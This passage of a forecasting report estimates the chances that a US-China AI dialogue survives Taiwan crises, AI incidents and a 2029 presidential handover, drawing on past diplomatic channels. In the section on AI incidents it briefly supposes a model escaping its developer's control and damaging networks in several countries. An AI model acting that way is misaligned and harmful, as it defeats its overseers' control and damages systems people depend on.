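Except for two rounds in 2027 and the use of the line, the ranges are judgements rather than calculations.

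### A Taiwan crisis

The effect of a Taiwan crisis would depend on its size. The four Taiwan crises in the combined table stopped, on average, 31 percent of the channels they tested, a smaller share than other crises did. The missile crisis of 1995 and 1996 and the arms sales of 2008 and 2010 stopped one channel in seven, but the Pelosi visit stopped eight in nine.

If Washington announced a large arms sale in early 2027, the chance of suspension would be about 20 percent, and the estimated chance of two rounds that year would fall from 44 to about 37 percent. China could suspend only some talks, as it did in July 2024, when it halted the nuclear consultation but continued others. The AI Dialogue would be at greater risk if Beijing believed Washington wanted it more than Beijing did.

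A crisis on the scale of Pelosi's visit would be far worse. It would carry an 80 percent chance of suspension, which would lower the estimate for two rounds in 2027 to about 10 percent. The estimate for a round in 2028 would fall much less, from 55 to about 40 percent, because China usually resumes talks within two years. It would therefore probably be a mistake to assume that such a crisis had ended the Dialogue for good.

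The incident channel would be least reliable in those months, when it would matter most. Beijing has answered only about a third of American calls over the relevant lines in past crises. A one-way notice is more likely to work than a call because it needs no reply. In September 2024, two months after it halted the nuclear consultation, China warned Washington of a missile test.

### A serious AI incident

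An AI incident could strengthen the talks or break them, depending on whether one government blames the other. Mythos seems to have helped persuade Washington to talk, and the 2021 ransomware attack on an American pipeline led to expert talks with Moscow. After an accident that frightened both governments, such as a model escaping its developer's control and damaging networks in several countries, the chance of two rounds in 2027 might rise to about 60 percent.

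If Washington charged Chinese officials with using AI to attack American companies, the chance of suspension would be about 55 percent, and the estimate for two rounds would fall to about 22 percent. The nearest precedent is May 2014, when China suspended the cyber working group on the day the United States brought hacking charges. Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne, so such a charge is possible.

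Attribution takes time and the first reports of an incident may be wrong, so a forecaster should move the estimate only slightly in the first days and wait to see whether either government names a culprit. An incident serious enough to report would also remove one of the four uncertainties about the warning line, doubling the chance of a confirmed warning to about 12 percent.

### A new president in 2029

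According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Past handovers stopped about 30 percent of channels on subjects that both American parties supported and about 80 percent of channels on subjects that divided them.

AI is closer to the first group. Biden and Trump both opened talks with China, although Trump took twenty months. Both parties also regard China as the main competitor, so a new president could object to the talks. A new president could instead keep the talks but drop the term "super intelligence", which would count as survival under the rule on successors. A 40 percent chance of stopping seems reasonable.

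If the Dialogue meets in 2028, it has a 60 percent chance of meeting in the new president's first year. If it has already faded, the chance is perhaps 15 percent, since a new administration might revive it. With a 55 percent chance of a 2028 meeting, the overall chance is 0.55 × 60 plus 0.45 × 15, or about 40 percent. In January 2029, a forecaster can replace the 55 percent with 100 or 0, depending on whether the Dialogue met. Statements during the 2028 campaign would also help, since the climate talks stopped after the candidate who opposed climate policy won.

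### What analysts expect

Godek and Elmgren examine past talks in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* and argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. They recommend a standing AI dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA).

The AI Dialogue starts poorly by their conditions. Its first deadline seems to have passed without a round, and its subject, the "risks and benefits" of AI, is broad. Only the condition about value looks satisfied. The MMCA talks, their model, also stopped for twenty months after Pelosi's visit. If the governments adopted a yearly schedule and a short list of topics, the estimate for a round in 2028 should rise by five to ten percentage points. The record with Beijing gives little support for a bigger change.

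Other assessments are mixed. A newsletter on AI safety in China summed up the mood in May 2026 in its title, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington would test the relationship. An estimate a little below even odds for 2027 falls between these views, but neither source gives a probability, so the agreement is loose.

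### Whether the old cases apply to AI

The main objection to this forecast is that AI differs too much from warships, climate data and missiles for the past to be a good guide. Some of the differences should help the talks. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2026 that a capable model can do harm anywhere, whether its maker is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing on the CISS website, sees agreement growing among the people who build AI systems, because leaders of AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about safety. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

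That last benefit could also deter Beijing. The Chinese military has long been reluctant to show its strengths and weaknesses to a stronger rival, and the nuclear laboratories' exchanges ended in a spying scandal. The problem is worse in AI safety, because a useful account of how a model failed may reveal how it works.

Other differences make the talks harder to sustain. AI is central to the rivalry, whereas fisheries and ozone never were. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese laboratories need while asking Beijing to share its testing methods. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI. The technology may also change more between two yearly meetings than warships did in a decade, so an agenda written in September 2026 could be out of date by the next meeting.

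These differences mostly affect whether the talks will be useful and whether officials will keep attending in quiet years. They matter less in a crisis. In January 1980 and again in August 2022, one government's decision stopped many channels at once, whatever their subjects. If the next crisis leads to a similar decision, the Dialogue's subject will probably not protect it.

A sceptic might still give the old cases only half the usual weight and assign even odds to the other half. That would raise the estimated chance of two rounds in 2027 from 44 to 47 percent. Doubts about the comparison therefore justify widening the range, but they barely change the central estimate.
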